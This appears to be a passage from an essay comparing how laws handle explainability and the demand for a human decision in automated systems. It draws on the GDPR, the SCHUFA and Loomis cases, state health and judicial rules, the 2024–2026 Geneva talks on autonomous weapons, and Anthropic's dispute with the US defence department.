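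EU law also allows a company to automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the company must still offer "human intervention" and a chance to contest the result. National laws can authorise automated decisions too, if they include suitable safeguards. So the EU treats a human decision as something people may give up.

The idea behind Article 22 is older than the systems people now call black boxes. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. When the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the European Community in 1992, it warned that officials might give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. This concern about automation bias also applies to a simple points system.

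A rule about decisions based "solely" on software is easy to evade by having a person sign at the end. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit scores banks use. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This extends Article 22 to what the first section called delegation in practice. The ruling also rested partly on the need for an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing.

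Article 14 of the AI Act combines the demand for an explanation with the demand for a person. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override them. The explanation is given to the overseer to help her do this. The same article generally forbids acting on a match from a remote face-recognition system unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person must be there to catch mistakes, since one would be enough if the legislature wanted a human decision for its own sake. Article 14 is among the provisions postponed to December 2027.

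### Judges

The AI Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Preambles help courts interpret EU laws but are not binding on their own. The binding articles allow courts to use AI to research and apply the law, as long as the system meets the requirements for high-risk uses.

American courts faced the question of secrecy earlier. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

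Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to state the other factors that support the sentence. Judges must also receive a written warning about the tool, including that its owner will not disclose how it weighs the inputs.

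So the court accepted an opaque system because a person made the decision, which is the reverse of accepting a machine's decision because someone can explain it. The court's warning may not achieve much because, unlike the warnings that helped people in the experiments, it is the same for every defendant. A judge who reads it learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

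Some newer rules require a person to make the decision, and that central demand doesn't mention secrecy. A 2025 Virginia statute requires the responsible official to make decisions about pretrial detention, sentencing and parole, among others, whatever an AI tool recommends. It would prohibit the use of AI described in the first section's bail case even if the defendant could read every rule in the system. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy that forbids judges in the state's district courts to use AI to reach findings or judgments "under any circumstances", because responsibility for a judgment lies fully with the judge. Explaining the software would not satisfy that requirement, since the software still could not take responsibility.

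### Doctors

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the patient does not need it. That decision "shall be made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" with the relevant competence. The statute also requires insurers to open their software to inspection, but passing inspection does not allow the software to refuse care on that ground.

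The software may still approve care without a doctor. If the legislature had thought that every medical decision needs a person, it would have covered approvals too. It apparently wanted to protect patients from wrongful refusals, and a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. Utah's pilot is more consistent with this aim than it looks, because the machine there gives patients something they asked for.

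California's rule does not guarantee that the doctor thinks about the patient. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In August 2025, Illinois came closer to what Weizenbaum wanted when it banned AI from providing therapy. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as keeping records. State officials said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect therapists' jobs.

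### Drafting a rule for weapons

An international text on autonomous weapons nearly included a reference to explanation. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a phrase.

In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that the latest draft no longer had a clause asking states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, does lack this clause. It came from an earlier version, probably that of May 2025, since the only later redrafting listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* concerns the definition of the weapons.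 The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the changes to this part of the text were meant to avoid duplication, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

The clause was back by July, when a draft required all four properties, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It had probably returned by 5 June, because the chair told delegates in September that they had had the text since that date. The clause was dropped in the final week.

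| Version | On explanation | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Effects "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| December 2025 | Clause gone. Testing and training should ensure that people understand the weapons | The same phrase, with a list of measures |
| June and July 2026 | All four properties back | Human judgement and control, with measures |
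| 3 September 2026 | "Explainable" dropped, the other three kept | Still under negotiation |
| Final report, September 2026 | All four gone. People must be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects | "Control and human judgment", with measures |

The delegates' reasons appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meetings. The United States objected to any abstract duty to understand a weapon, saying "No such norm exists under IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). It was willing to discuss some of the terms if the text tied them to existing rules, such as the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. Russia said nobody had made clear what the terms meant. Turkey pointed out that no one can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns.

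Pakistan gave the fullest defence of requiring weapons to be explainable. A commander cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful unless she can anticipate what the weapon will do, so it must be predictable and reliable. After the attack, nobody can investigate it or hold anyone to account unless the weapon is traceable and explainable. Wood's argument leads to much the same distinction between what is needed before an attack and what is needed after it. In Pakistan's argument, explanation is valuable because it makes investigation and accountability possible, which does not imply that the weapon's target is owed an explanation.

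According to another United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". It said that in technical usage "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an output, which is closely related to explaining it. The next day's draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". If Britain was right about what "traceable" means, little was lost at that stage.

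Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted the loss of "explainable", according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. The United States preferred to delete the rest of the clause too, and Israel supported it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms and a reference to ethical considerations. The chair presented the result the following week and said that the report still required people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement is considerably weaker than requiring an account of why a weapon fired.

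### What "human control" meant in Geneva

Human control lasted longer, partly because states could agree on the words without agreeing on what the words required. At the start of the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". By the last day the phrase was "control and human judgment", which doesn't specify who or what exercises control. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece accepted the new order because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control. According to the United Nations transcript for the last day, Turkey said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control". Russia said afterwards that each state should choose its own forms of control.

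The measures in the drafts include a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, a rule that only a person can change the mission, and a way to switch the weapon off. An army could take all these measures and still send out a drone that picked the conscript in the river by itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The measures rest on the assumption that they can. Unlike the Virginia statute, which requires a person to decide each case, the weapons text requires people to control a system that decides cases.

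The December draft contained one provision that would have protected the conscript. It recommended restricting autonomous weapons to attacking military objects, which would have ruled out using them against people, whether or not anyone could explain the weapons. But its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and it had been removed by July. The Red Cross wanted to go further and ban any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase that echoes the landmine treaty. It argued that such weapons would probably hit civilians and surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. These arguments are about consequences, and most of them would not apply to an accurate weapon used by a disciplined force.

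The UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights, has used language closer to the dignity objection. It has said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. In the passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, the committee advises states not to develop or use such weapons unless their use conforms with that right. Explaining a drone's decisions would not give it compassion. But the committee's exception suggests that it would allow a machine without compassion in some circumstances, which Heyns would not.

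### The review conference and the two powers

In November 2026 the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report, and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Monitors from the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

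The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said more broadly that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither government said whether its reason was error, escalation or the moral standing of the people an AI system might kill. Bessent's word "involved" could also cover an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

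### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

In a February statement explaining why Anthropic would not support autonomous weapons, Dario Amodei wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons would need oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist, and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable. But he objected to surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, a problem that better software would not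 fix.

By the full-explanation test, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was not really about opacity. An opaque weapon with a good enough record and proper oversight might meet the objection, and interpretability could help establish that such a weapon was reliable. But a company in a dispute with a military customer has reasons to choose the least confrontational argument, and some people at Anthropic may hold a moral objection that the statement left out. The department said it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful use.

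### Lawmakers' reasons

Lawmakers require explanations mostly so that people can contest a decision or officials can investigate it. They give more mixed reasons for requiring a person, who is meant to catch mistakes, hear the other side and take responsibility. Only the last of these reasons closely resembles the philosophical claim that people are owed a human decision, and even that can mean simply that somebody must be available to blame.

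A rule requiring a person is also easier to enforce than one requiring an explanation. A regulator can check whether a doctor signed a refusal. To check whether an explanation is faithful, she would need experts and access to the system, and even the experts might not be able to tell if the system is a neural network. A legislature that cared only about opacity might therefore still require a person, as the best substitute it could enforce. The many rules that do so are thus weaker evidence than they seem that lawmakers would reject a machine whose decisions could be explained. The French law of 1978 is better evidence, because lawmakers wrote it when programmers could generally say what their software did.

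Judges wrote the Kerala policy, and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the rule that only clinicians may deny care. They may be right that patients and defendants are better off with a professional in charge, but their own interests gave them a reason to say so even if it were false.

The law also cannot settle what is morally owed. The final report on weapons omits explainability largely because the group needed everyone's agreement. The same governments, with the same opinions, would quite possibly have kept it under majority voting. Whether an army owes the farmer's family an explanation of why its drone fired can hardly depend on the voting rules in Geneva.
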